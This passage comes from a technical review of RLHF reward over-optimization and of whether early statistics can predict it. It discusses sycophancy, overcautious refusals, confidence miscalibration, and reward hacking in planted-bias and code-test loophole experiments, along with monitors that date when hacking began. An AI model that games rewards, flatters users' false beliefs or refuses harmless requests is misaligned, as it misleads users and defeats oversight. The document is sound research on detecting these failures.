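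Wang and colleagues plotted the share of claims and the regraded score throughout training, which is close to a test of timing. However, regrading could lower only the scores of responses that the search had flagged, so the regraded score could not diverge from the original until the search began flagging responses. The paper gives no lead time. Measuring one would require independently grading every response at each checkpoint, flagged or not.

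### Hedging can move in either direction

Reward models can also favor expressions of confidence milder than claims of perfect correctness. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line with a random confidence score, either from 7 to 10 or from 0 to 3, to answers from a standard test set for reward models. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. They scored the worse of two different answers higher much more often when it had a high confidence score and the better answer had a low one.

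As expected, training against such a reward made policies sound more confident. After PPO, their stated confidence matched their accuracy less well, although accuracy generally improved. An alarm for growing confidence would therefore be justified only if the gold score measured honesty about uncertainty as well as correct answers.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to fine-tune the reward model so that it favored high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The other left the reward model alone and changed the reward to

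r + 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

where r is the reward for the answer without its confidence line, the average is a running one over recent answers, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer one point below average loses 0.8 if the policy states 90% confidence and gains 0.8 if it states 10%. Both remedies made stated confidence more accurate than ordinary PPO did, with similar or better accuracy on the questions themselves.

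*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes an experiment on wording within sentences, rather than a number on a separate line. Reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with strengthening words, and gave negative rewards to statements with weakening words. If those preferences carry over to a policy, it should use fewer hedges, but also fewer words such as "definitely". A combined count of both kinds of word would still fall, but it would not show whether the policy had become more confident or just plainer.

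Rewards that punish errors heavily can push the other way, toward hedging. Suppose a model answers a question with a stated confidence c between 0 and 1, and its reward is 1 − (1 − c)² if it is right and −k × c² if it is wrong. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest at a stated confidence of 80% when k = 1, 67% when the penalty is doubled (k = 2) and 89% when it is halved (k = 0.5). *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested a range of such rewards and found that those favoring underconfidence or overconfidence tended to produce the matching bias. InstructGPT's tendency to hedge may be a less deliberate example, since its labelers were told to reward epistemic humility.

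Length makes hedge counts harder to interpret. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned a reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers. Both answers in each pair gave sound advice, and the label favored the politer one. The average pair looked like this:

| | Politer answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 138.5 | 107.2 | +29% |
| Hedges per answer | 6.05 | 4.43 | +37% |
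| Hedges per 100 tokens | 4.37 | 4.13 | +6% |

Correcting for length removes most of the difference in hedging. Exclamation marks appeared in 41% of the politer answers and none of the others. A reward model trained on data like these could learn to favor politeness, length, hedges or exclamation marks. A policy trained against that reward model might then use more hedges just because its answers were longer.

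The fine-tuned reward model seemed to become more sensitive to hedges. Puri and Prakash tested it on 799 new pairs of answers, one harmful and one sound. Its preferences correlated with the difference in hedge counts at 0.26, compared with 0.07 for the original model. The harmful answers were slightly shorter but had about 33% more hedges per token. The original model never preferred the harmful answer, while the fine-tuned one did so in 9.5% of pairs. Puri and Prakash suggest that hedging may explain this, but the politer training answers were also vaguer and more reassuring, so training on them would also favor harmful reassurance.

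A length penalty can also reduce hedging, because hedges take up words. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that such a penalty removes the hedging that reward models already score lower, but doesn't test this directly. A developer who adds a length penalty should therefore expect fewer hedges per answer and also check hedges per 100 words.

None of these experiments tracked hedge words alongside a gold score during training. Leng and colleagues compared models' stated confidence before and after PPO, and Puri and Prakash did not train a policy against their reward model.

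### Refusals need two rates

In 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* described early policies that gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed mild unhappiness. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. A simple refusal can score well on harmlessness when someone is trying to elicit harmful content, whereas a helpful answer takes more skill, so a policy can learn to refuse first. A refusal classifier might miss this failure, since advice to see a therapist doesn't look like a refusal.

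A single refusal rate can't distinguish a safer policy from one that refuses too much. Each hypothetical policy below receives 500 harmless and 500 harmful requests.

| Policy | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | All requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2% | 80% | 41% |
| Safer | 2% | 98% | 50% |
| Overcautious | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Worse on both | 22% | 60% | 41% |

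The combined refusal rate is the same for the safer policy and the overcautious one, and it doesn't change for the policy that got worse on both kinds of request. It also depends on the mix of prompts. If a tenth of the requests were harmful, the starting policy would refuse about 10% of all requests instead of 41%, with no change in its behavior.

The harmless set should include requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Lambert attributes many of the needless refusals of 2023 to models reacting to individual words. Requests for recipes or travel advice would rarely trigger that mistake, so the refusal rate on a test made up of them could stay near zero even if the model often refused harmless technical questions.

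Measuring small rates also requires large samples. With 500 harmless prompts and one response to each, a rise from 2% to 4% means ten more refusals, which is slightly less than two standard errors if the samples are independent. Reusing the same prompts at every checkpoint removes some noise. A developer could also sample several responses to the prompts that already produce occasional refusals, since a small change in the policy is likely to appear there first.

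The developer should measure the policy directly, not the finished product. Lambert notes that modern chat applications often have separate safety filters that intercept prompts and responses. A change to a filter can raise the product's refusal rate even when nobody has retrained the policy. Lambert also says that needless refusals have become less prominent since 2023, as developers settled on a narrower set of harms. An alarm threshold from that time could be far too high for a model whose rate of needless refusals now starts close to zero.

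Neither the 2022 paper nor Lambert's account tracks refusals of harmless requests against a gold score across checkpoints. They show that models can refuse too often, but not whether refusals start to rise before helpfulness falls. The order may be hard to determine even with good data, because a needless refusal is itself unhelpful and lowers the gold score immediately.

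## Controlled experiments on agreement with the user

Agreement with a user's false belief is a fault in itself, like a needless refusal, so it immediately lowers the gold score on any prompt that contains such a belief. To give early warning, it would have to rise on a set of test prompts before people notice worse answers in ordinary use. None of the experiments below tested whether it does. But researchers have tried to predict from the reward model alone whether training will increase agreement, which they have not done for the other statistics.

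### Beliefs, pushback and feedback

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) introduced tests that later studies still use. The simplest compares a model's accuracy with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is Sydney, but I'm really not sure". A wrong hint lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. In a variant called mimicry, the user asks for an analysis of a famous poem but names the wrong poet, and the test counts how often the model repeats the mistake without correcting it.

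In the pushback test, the user replies to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In the feedback test, the user asks for comments on an argument, a poem or a math solution. In one version the user claims to have written the text or to like it, and in the other the user says they did not write it or dislike it. The feedback should be the same in both versions because the text is the same.

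A program can score multiple-choice answers. It can also score mimicry, in which the model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, by searching the response for the wrong poet's name. Free-form answers and feedback usually need a judge model. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether each piece of feedback was more positive than the feedback the model gave when the user expressed no preference.

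How often a model switches to the user's suggested answer can be scored automatically, but a fall in this flip rate is weak evidence that the model has become less sycophantic, because training may also have strengthened its preference for its own answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, read the probabilities that models gave to each answer letter. They used "gap" for a model's initial preference for its own answer over the user's suggestion, measured in log-odds, and "push" for the amount by which the suggestion reduced that gap. The answer can flip to the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as the gap. If training raises the gap from 1 to 4 and the push from 2 to 3, a model that used to flip no longer does, although the user influences it more than before. Post-training did make the models much firmer,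 multiplying their typical lead over the second-best answer by between two and twenty.

These tests also need controls for influences other than the user's opinion. Yao and colleagues found that the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which is not a recommendation, had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation. The control for the pushback test is a second message that applies no pressure. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) describes a test in which a moral verdict was written into the conversation as if the model had given it, followed by a neutral remark. One early version of Olmo 3 still abandoned the verdict about 46% of the time.

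Agreement is also often correct, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, labeled whether each user's claim was valid and counted only inappropriate agreement. Their judge model matched human labels on about 92% of 299 examples, which is accurate enough to detect large differences but may not be reliable when the rate changes by only a point or two during a run.

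### What people and reward models chose

To find out what people favor when they compare responses, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from a public preference dataset using 23 features, such as "more truthful" or "matches the user's beliefs". From these descriptions, a statistical model correctly predicted which response people had picked 71.3% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though people also favored more truthful responses. No single feature changed the chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points.

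They then wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a short, plain correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The sycophantic responses were unusually convincing because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. A typical policy would write weaker ones at the start of training, though optimization could make them more persuasive.

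The preference for agreement varies widely between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a judge model to compare how much preferred and rejected responses agreed with the user. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues studied, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators from five countries. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Reward models trained on these two datasets could therefore push agreement in opposite directions on the same prompt.

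### One reward model, opposite changes

Sharma and colleagues optimized against the Claude 2 reward model with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling. Feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, but the researchers reported no such rise in sycophantic answers to factual questions. Mimicry and sycophantic answers both became less common under best-of-n sampling with up to 32 samples from a version of Claude 1.3.

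Mimicry thus moved in opposite directions under the same reward model. The two setups differed in both starting policy and method, so even the direction of change that should trigger an alarm would not carry over from one to the other.

Although the rates fell, the reward model still favored some sycophantic responses over truthful ones. The researchers made a second version of it by inserting a request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. Selecting with that version produced less sycophancy than selecting with the original. They also chose among 4,096 responses from a policy told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the original reward model's choices were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always took a truthful response if there was one. An alarm for rising agreement would not have detected this problem, because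 agreement was falling.

The sycophancy curves come without human ratings of overall quality, so they cannot show whether agreement with the user rose before or after the answers got worse.

### From labeler bias to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues worked out when labelers' choices produce a reward that favors agreement. Take pairs in which one response endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it, and let P be the chance that labelers pick the endorsement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two rewards differ by log[P / (1 − P)]. Two averages then matter:

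B = average of log[P / (1 − P)] over these pairs

reward gap = average reward of agreeing responses − average reward of correcting responses

If labelers' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons, the two are equal. A positive B then means that light optimization raises agreement on that prompt.

Suppose labelers pick the agreeing response 60% of the time in every such pair, which gives a reward gap of 0.41. If the starting policy agrees with the false belief in 10% of its responses, exponential reweighting raises that to 14% at t = 1 and 46% at t = 5, so a mild preference among labelers can become a common fault in the policy.

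But a majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive gap. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat any correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Labelers still choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but B is about −0.09, because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Counting how often labelers choose agreement can therefore give the wrong forecast.

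Real choices never fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues allow for this with a second result:

reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on these pairs, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.03, the correction is 0.33. Labelers would have to prefer agreement in about 58% of comparisons, consistently across pairs, for the formula to guarantee a positive gap. The researchers also constructed a case in which B is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward has a gap of −0.07.

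They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also labels the responses, since that person may hold the misconception in the prompt. The large margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users judge responses to their own prompts, is consistent with this. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet compared labels from prompt writers with labels from other people on the same prompts.

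### How common the gap was, and what it predicted

Shapira and colleagues then looked for the gap in three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They built their prompts by adding a user's hint or a challenge to factual questions from Sharma and colleagues. For each prompt, they sampled 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, and compared the average rewards.

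On most prompts, correcting the user had a higher average reward than agreeing, but agreeing scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was similar across the reward models and question sets, and slightly higher for "Are you sure?" challenges than for hints.

To test the gap as a predictor, they split the prompts by its sign and applied best-of-n to a different model from the one whose responses they had used to measure it. As n grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts with a positive gap and decreased on those with a negative one. This is fairly strong evidence that the gap's sign predicts the direction of the change, because the prediction held for a new model. But the test compared groups of prompts, so it doesn't show how often the prediction is right for individual prompts.

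They also compared a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with a public version trained further with PPO. The PPO version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts, but this is weaker support because that version was probably trained against a reward model other than the three they had measured.

Agreement can rise overall even if the reward favors correction on most prompts. Suppose the starting policy agrees 20% of the time on every prompt, and the reward gap is +1 on 35% of prompts and −0.3 on the rest. The average gap is about +0.16, so light optimization raises agreement overall. A developer who knew only the share of prompts with a positive gap would predict a fall.

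The two instructions may have changed the style of the responses as well as how much they agreed with the user. An instruction to support the user tends to produce encouraging, confident prose, which reward models may score highly regardless of content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the measured gap could come from style rather than agreement.

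### A forecast before training

Because a developer can measure the reward gap before the run begins, it is a forecast, whereas an alarm has to wait for the policy to change. A developer could sample responses to prompts with false beliefs, sort them into agreeing and correcting, score them with the reward model and estimate

early change in agreement ≈ t × average of (share agreeing × share correcting × reward gap)

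with the average taken over prompts. If the result is positive, the developer can fix the labels or the reward before spending anything on reinforcement learning. In the example above, the estimate is a rise of about 2.5 percentage points at t = 1.

Sampling without special instructions avoids the style problem but can leave few agreeing responses to score. A policy that agrees 2% of the time would produce only two or three in 128 samples. Instructed sampling can supply enough agreeing responses, but the developer should then use ordinary samples to measure how often the policy agrees.

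The forecast is most reliable at low pressure. At high pressure, a few responses with extreme rewards can reverse the direction, as in the hedging example in the theory section. A small sample may not contain any of these responses. If 1% of corrections earn an extreme reward, a sample of 64 corrections has a 53% chance of including none.

The gap also doesn't predict when people will notice, because its formula includes neither a gold score nor a training step. If the labelers liked being agreed with, early testers may like it too, as early testers of the April 2025 GPT-4o update did.

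### Agreement during a run

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured agreement at several points in the same training runs, which few others have done. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against judge models that followed different rubrics. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one rubric rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. The social harmony rubric, for example, rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A separate judge then graded responses to about 3,300 test prompts.

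The average difference in inappropriate agreement between the paired runs grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. At the end, the rate was 39.9% with the rubrics that rewarded the values, 36.9% with their opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge.

The gap in agreement between the paired runs appeared early but grew slowly, by roughly a quarter of a point per 100 steps, with no sudden change that could trigger an alarm. The early gap is detectable only because the study averaged 20 pairs of runs. For a single pair, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points if the two sets of responses are independent, so the gap at step 250 would be indistinguishable from noise. A developer with one run would also have no opposite run for comparison. Reading the social harmony rubric would have given an earlier and clearer warning.

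The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to reward sycophancy. Twenty random values produced differences in both directions. The researchers didn't publish a measure of overall quality for the same checkpoints, so the lead time, if there was one, is unknown.

### Agreement between training stages

Other studies compare the models that developers released after each stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open model families, with GPT models as judges. The tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pushback, sided with the user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image when giving personal advice. Each cell below gives the percentage of sycophantic responses after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and in the final model.

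| Model | Gives up a correct answer | Sides with the user's opinion | Protects the user's self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53 → 48 → 43 | 92 → 92 → 92 | 77 → 74 → 75 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 61 → 64 → 68 | 80 → 82 → 94 | 84 → 88 → 87 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 51 → 45 → 46 | 85 → 92 → 94 | 75 → 74 → 74 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The effect depended on the test, as preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give up a correct answer but more likely to echo users' opinions. The largest late increase, almost 12 points for Olmo 3 on the opinion test, came during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, after preference training.

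Preference training for these families used DPO or a closely related method rather than reinforcement learning against a reward model, so the table is only indirect evidence about over-optimization. Much of their fine-tuning data also came from models that had already been through preference training, and this data may have passed on the effects of that training.

Studies disagree about when models start to give in to pushback. Yao and colleagues, whose test needed no judge, found that base models largely kept their answers when a user objected without offering an alternative, while every later checkpoint gave in more often. Huang and Cai followed 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories and found that yielding usually appeared before post-training. Olmo 3 7B was more likely to abandon a verdict after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark, and this gap grew from 24 to 59 percentage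 points within 2,000 steps after instruction data entered late pretraining. The studies probably disagree partly because their tests differed. Huang and Cai supplied the model's first verdict, while Yao and colleagues let the model choose its own.

The average rate at which a model yields can also stay steady while the questions it yields on change. Huang and Cai found that models trained from the same base by different routes gave in on different questions. When they used an earlier checkpoint to predict which questions the final Tülu 3 70B would yield on most, 90% of the predictions were right if the checkpoint came from the model's own preceding stage, but only 50% if it came from another model with the same base. Developers should therefore use the policy they are about to train to select test prompts for a new run, and include some on which it doesn't yet yield.

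## Direct tests of prediction: can earlier measurements forecast later reward hacking?

The reward gap predicts which way agreement will move, but not when. A test of early warning has to take measurements partway through a run, use them to predict the policy's later behavior, and check that prediction. Three studies from 2026 come close to this. One included length, lexical diversity and repetition among its predictors, and the other two examined how soon a policy would start using a known trick. All three used judge models or test programs for grading, so none shows when readers would have noticed a problem.

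### Predicting one checkpoint ahead

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) analyzed saved outputs from small training runs, with policies about the size of GPT-2. Most were trained with PPO against a learned reward model, under KL penalties of different strengths, and the rest with DPO or supervised fine-tuning alone. The analysis followed 64 prompts across checkpoints. Two judge models, by default Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

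Each of the 1,920 data points was one prompt at two neighboring checkpoints. Abahana counted a data point as reward hacking if the proxy reward rose and Claude's rating fell, even slightly. That happened in 127 data points, or 6.6%. The share was 14.5% under PPO with no KL penalty and zero under DPO and supervised fine-tuning.

In one of these cases, the earlier answer to a question about tax software named H&R Block and TurboTax, while the later answer named two invented products, "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy reward rose from −0.38 to −0.20 while Claude's rating dropped from 6 to 2. Counts of length or repeated words would probably have missed this, since replacing real product names with invented ones needn't make an answer longer or more repetitive.

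Abahana then fitted a logistic regression to predict which pairs would show hacking, using only measurements from the earlier checkpoint. The measurements were the proxy reward, both judges' ratings and the difference between them, the reward model's uncertainty, KL divergence, length, distinct-1, distinct-2 and repetition. Abahana trained the regression on 70% of the pairs and tested it on the other 30%. Its AUROC was 0.821, meaning it gave a randomly chosen hacking pair a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-hacking pair 82% of the time.

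### What that means in alarms

The predictor had an AUROC of 0.82, but most of its alarms were false because hacking was rare. The test set had about 576 pairs, of which about 38 were hacking. At the reported recall of 0.789, the predictor flagged 30 of them and missed 8. At the reported precision of 0.167, it also raised 150 false alarms, which made up five-sixths of all its alarms.

The alarms could still save some work. A reviewer who read all 180 flagged answers would find 30 cases, while 180 answers picked at random would contain about 12. Abahana recommends using the score to decide where to add judge calls or human review, and advises against treating it as proof that a run is safe. The recall is also uncertain because the test set has only 38 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 89% even if the pairs are independent.

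The next table shows how the mix of true and false alarms would change with the frequency of hacking, assuming the model still caught 79% of hacking cases and raised false alarms on 28% of the other pairs.

| Share of pairs that are hacking | True alarms per 1,000 pairs | False alarms per 1,000 pairs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 276 | 3% |
| 6.6% (all runs) | 52 | 260 | 17% |
| 14.5% (PPO without a KL penalty) | 114 | 238 | 32% |
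| 30% | 237 | 195 | 55% |

Alarms are least reliable when hacking has just begun, which is when a developer most needs them. Each alarm also covers only one prompt. If false alarms were spread evenly, about 18 of the 64 prompts would trigger one at every checkpoint of a healthy run, so a developer would have to watch for a rise in the number of alarms.

The number of alarms depends heavily on the chosen alarm level. Abahana also fitted a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its AUROC was almost the same, at 0.813, but at its default setting it raised only about 17 alarms, four of them correct.

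### How much of it is foresight

The best predictor in the logistic regression was Claude's earlier rating. This isn't a cheap behavioral statistic, and it may work simply because a high rating has more room to fall.

Random noise alone can produce a high AUROC here. Suppose that training changes nothing, and that the judge's rating of an answer and the proxy reward are each independently high or low with equal probability at every checkpoint. "Hacking" then means that the proxy reward happened to go from low to high while the rating went from high to low, which occurs in one pair in 16, or 6.25%. Raising an alarm whenever the earlier rating is high and the earlier proxy reward is low would catch every case, with a precision of 25% and an AUROC of 0.90. In Abahana's fitted model, a high earlier rating also raised the predicted risk, and a high earlier proxy reward lowered it.

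The published counts suggest that this kind of noise matters. Both the proxy reward and Claude's rating changed in 448 pairs. In 127 of them, the proxy reward rose while the rating fell, which counts as hacking. The opposite happened in 122, both rose in 100, and both fell in 99. If the two changes were unrelated, about 115 pairs would have counted as hacking, only slightly fewer than the 127 observed. Each judge also rated each answer only once. When Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.2, the hacking cases dropped to 86.

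Another problem is that Abahana split the pairs at random, so the same prompts and training runs appear in both the training and test sets. Ranking the pairs only by their training setting, with no measurement of any answer, gives an AUROC of about 0.75 on the published counts. Measurements such as KL divergence and length could have helped the regression recognize the setting. Abahana discloses the random split and describes the result as discrimination within one collection of runs, which may not carry over to new prompts or runs.

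The coefficients for the behavioral statistics are harder to explain. The next table gives the factor by which the predicted odds of hacking change when a measurement rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed.

| Measurement at the earlier checkpoint | Change in the odds of hacking |
|---|---|
| Claude's rating | × 2.6 |
| Length | × 1.6 |
| Distinct-1 | × 1.6 |
| KL divergence | × 0.76 |
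| Distinct-2 | × 0.75 |
| Repetition | × 0.71 |
| Proxy reward | × 0.65 |

Here, answers with more varied words and less repetition were more likely to go wrong next, although practitioners associate over-optimization with repetitive text. Perhaps these answers were better to begin with and had more quality to lose. The coefficients for distinct-1 and distinct-2 also have opposite signs, which often happens when a regression includes two closely related measurements. Neither is a safe basis for an alarm, and Abahana warns against interpreting any of the coefficients as causal.

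Length was a slightly better predictor. At the later checkpoint, answers averaged 59 words in the hacking pairs and 52 in the others. But answers had become shorter since the earlier checkpoint, by about four words in the hacking pairs and three in the others, so an alarm for growing answers would not have gone off. The runs capped answers at 96 tokens during training, which left them little room to grow.

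All the reported models used the judges' ratings as inputs, so the study doesn't show how well length, diversity and repetition alone would predict hacking. Length and the two distinct-n measures accounted for about a third of the total importance in the random forest, but we can't tell from that how accurate the model would be without the ratings. A fairer test would be to fit a model on those three statistics alone, evaluate it on entire held-out runs, and compare it with a model that uses only KL divergence. The saved outputs should be enough for this.

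Even a good result would not give a developer enough warning. The prediction extends only to the next evaluated checkpoint, which is 100 to 400 steps away in the published examples. It also applies to individual prompts, and average quality hardly declined in these runs. Average proxy reward rose while the average rating fell in only 4 of the 31 transitions between checkpoints, and in none once Abahana ignored changes smaller than 0.1.

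Between steps 600 and 1,000 of the PPO run without a KL penalty, Claude's average rating rose, but 19% of the prompts met the definition of hacking. A developer who wants to catch a problem while it affects only some prompts should keep the scores for each prompt. The same probably applies to behavioral statistics, because mean length can stay flat while answers to a few prompts become much longer.

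### Planting a bias and dating its takeover

Dating reward hacking is easier when the researchers create the flaw themselves, as they did in the biased-judge experiments of *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In their test environment, CHERRL, they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on general instructions and on medical questions. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second judge looked for a particular feature, such as a favored word, a polite closing phrase, a three-part format or praise of the response itself. The reward was

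proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The clean score is the rubric score without the bonus, and it serves as the gold score. Qwen3.5-27B produces both the clean score and the bonus, so the clean score has any other biases that model has.

Onset again means that the reward gap and the frequency of the trick have both passed their thresholds. A gap of 0.10, for example, means that a fifth of all responses earn the bonus. The researchers averaged both measures over five steps and used a text search to count the trick only among top-scoring responses. Any single choice of thresholds would be arbitrary, so they tried 12 combinations and took the most common answer.

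In four of the six runs that hacked, all 12 combinations agreed on the onset to within 14 steps. The format trick spread so gradually that its onset could be anywhere from step 301 to step 443, so a lead time shorter than 142 steps would mean little for that run.

The researchers also found an early measurement that tracked the differences in onset between biases. For each bias, they took the responses from the first 60 steps, before any run had reached its onset, and called a response successful if its clean score was above 0.5. They then computed an odds ratio:

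odds ratio = (odds that a successful response has the feature) / (odds that an unsuccessful response has it)

If 20% of successful responses and 30% of unsuccessful ones praise themselves, the odds of self-praise are 0.25 and 0.43, and the odds ratio is 0.58. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful responses.

| Run | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|
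| Medical, polite closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical, favored phrase | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, favored words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each set of prompts, runs with a higher odds ratio had an earlier onset. Six runs are very few, and chance would produce this order in both sets about once in 36 tries. But the pattern also held at other bonus sizes, and the theory of reweighting predicts it.

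Suppose the clean scores of responses with the feature are the same as those of the rest, apart from a constant shift c. Exponential reweighting then multiplies the odds of the feature by

exp(t × (0.5 + c))

A feature that comes with worse answers has a negative c, which cancels part of the bonus and slows the feature's spread. A feature that starts in 1% of responses reaches 20% at t = 6.4 when c is zero, and at t = 10.7 when c is −0.2.

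The starting share matters just as much. With c at zero but a starting share of 0.1%, the feature doesn't reach 20% until t = 11. This may be why two of the eight planted biases never took hold. The researchers suspect that polite closings were too rare in responses to general instructions, and the three-part format too rare in medical answers, for the model to learn them in time. An odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is, so a developer should count that as well.

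How fast each feature spread after onset also depended on how reliably Qwen3-4B could produce it on request. When asked, the model produced the favored words every time, self-praise 95% of the time and the three-part format only 66% of the time. The three-part format was also the slowest to spread. In the other runs, the feature became at least 40% more frequent within 100 steps of onset, so an alarm that waited for onset would have left little time to respond.

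The odds ratio is an early measurement, but calculating it required knowledge of which feature earned the bonus and a score that excluded the bonus. A developer with an ordinary reward model has neither. The nearest equivalent would be to list suspicious features, have a strong judge grade some early responses, and check which features earn extra proxy reward without coming with worse answers. This requires some grading, but much less than grading every checkpoint.

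Onset by this rule also doesn't mean that quality has started to fall, because the rule doesn't test whether the clean score is dropping. On a medical benchmark, the original model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The policies that learned the favored phrase and the polite closing scored 44.4 and 43.2, so they improved less than the policy without a planted bias but ended no worse than the original model. Only the self-praising policy got worse, at 36.1. A count of the trick's own phrases can't be fairly tested as a predictor of this onset, because that count is part of the definition.

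### Finding an onset afterwards

The same researchers built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when hacking began. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and proxy rewards from each step, but not the clean score or the bonus. It can sample responses, run calculations and record hypotheses. In successful cases, it compared early responses with late ones, identified a possible trick, measured how often the trick occurred at a few steps in between, and then searched the steps where the frequency rose.

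The researchers compared it with a simpler monitor that looked at three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. Both monitors used Qwen3.5-plus.

| Run | Onset | Agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, polite closing | 68 | 75 | None |
| Medical, favored phrase | 91 | 86 | None |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 454 | None |
| Instructions, favored words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
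| Instructions, three-part format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent was off by 20 steps on average, and most of that came from the format run, whose onset was vague. The fixed monitor missed three runs, and still missed three when it was also given the proxy rewards. Its estimates also varied more between repeated trials, with a typical spread of about 160 steps compared with about 8 for the agent.

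A polite closing phrase looks harmless in any single response and becomes suspicious only when it appears in nearly all late responses but few early ones. Like the agent, cheap statistics compare checkpoints, which gives them an advantage over a judge that reads one response at a time. The agent also costs only about five cents per run, though that covers only reading existing logs.

But the agent finds the onset of reward hacking by working backwards from the end of a run, where the hack is obvious. A developer who needs a warning doesn't have those late responses yet. When allowed only a few tool calls, the agent often placed the onset near the end of the log. To test it as an alarm, researchers would have to give it only the first 50 steps, then the first 100, and so on, and record when it first flagged reward hacking.

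They would also have to include healthy runs. The evaluation used the six runs in which hacking occurred and left out the two in which it didn't, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. Some signs suggest that false alarms could be a problem for agents of this kind. Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on a Haiku model, placed the onset of hacking in the medical self-praise run at step 158, which was 302 steps too early, and gave growing length as the reason. The answers may well have been getting longer, but length wasn't the planted flaw.

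### Forecasting a run before it starts

A developer could avoid having to catch reward hacking in time by predicting it before training begins. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried this in *SimHack*. They collected 325 reinforcement learning runs of two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In most runs, the model could write its own test function and have its code pass that instead of the real tests. In the others, it could hard-code the answers to the examples in the prompt.

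These rewards came from programs, not from a reward model, so the study isn't about over-optimizing a learned reward. Hidden tests also let the researchers label each response as correct, hacking or neither, and nobody can label chat answers as cleanly. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the responses were hacking, which is a much later stage than onset in CHERRL, where a fifth of responses might be enough.

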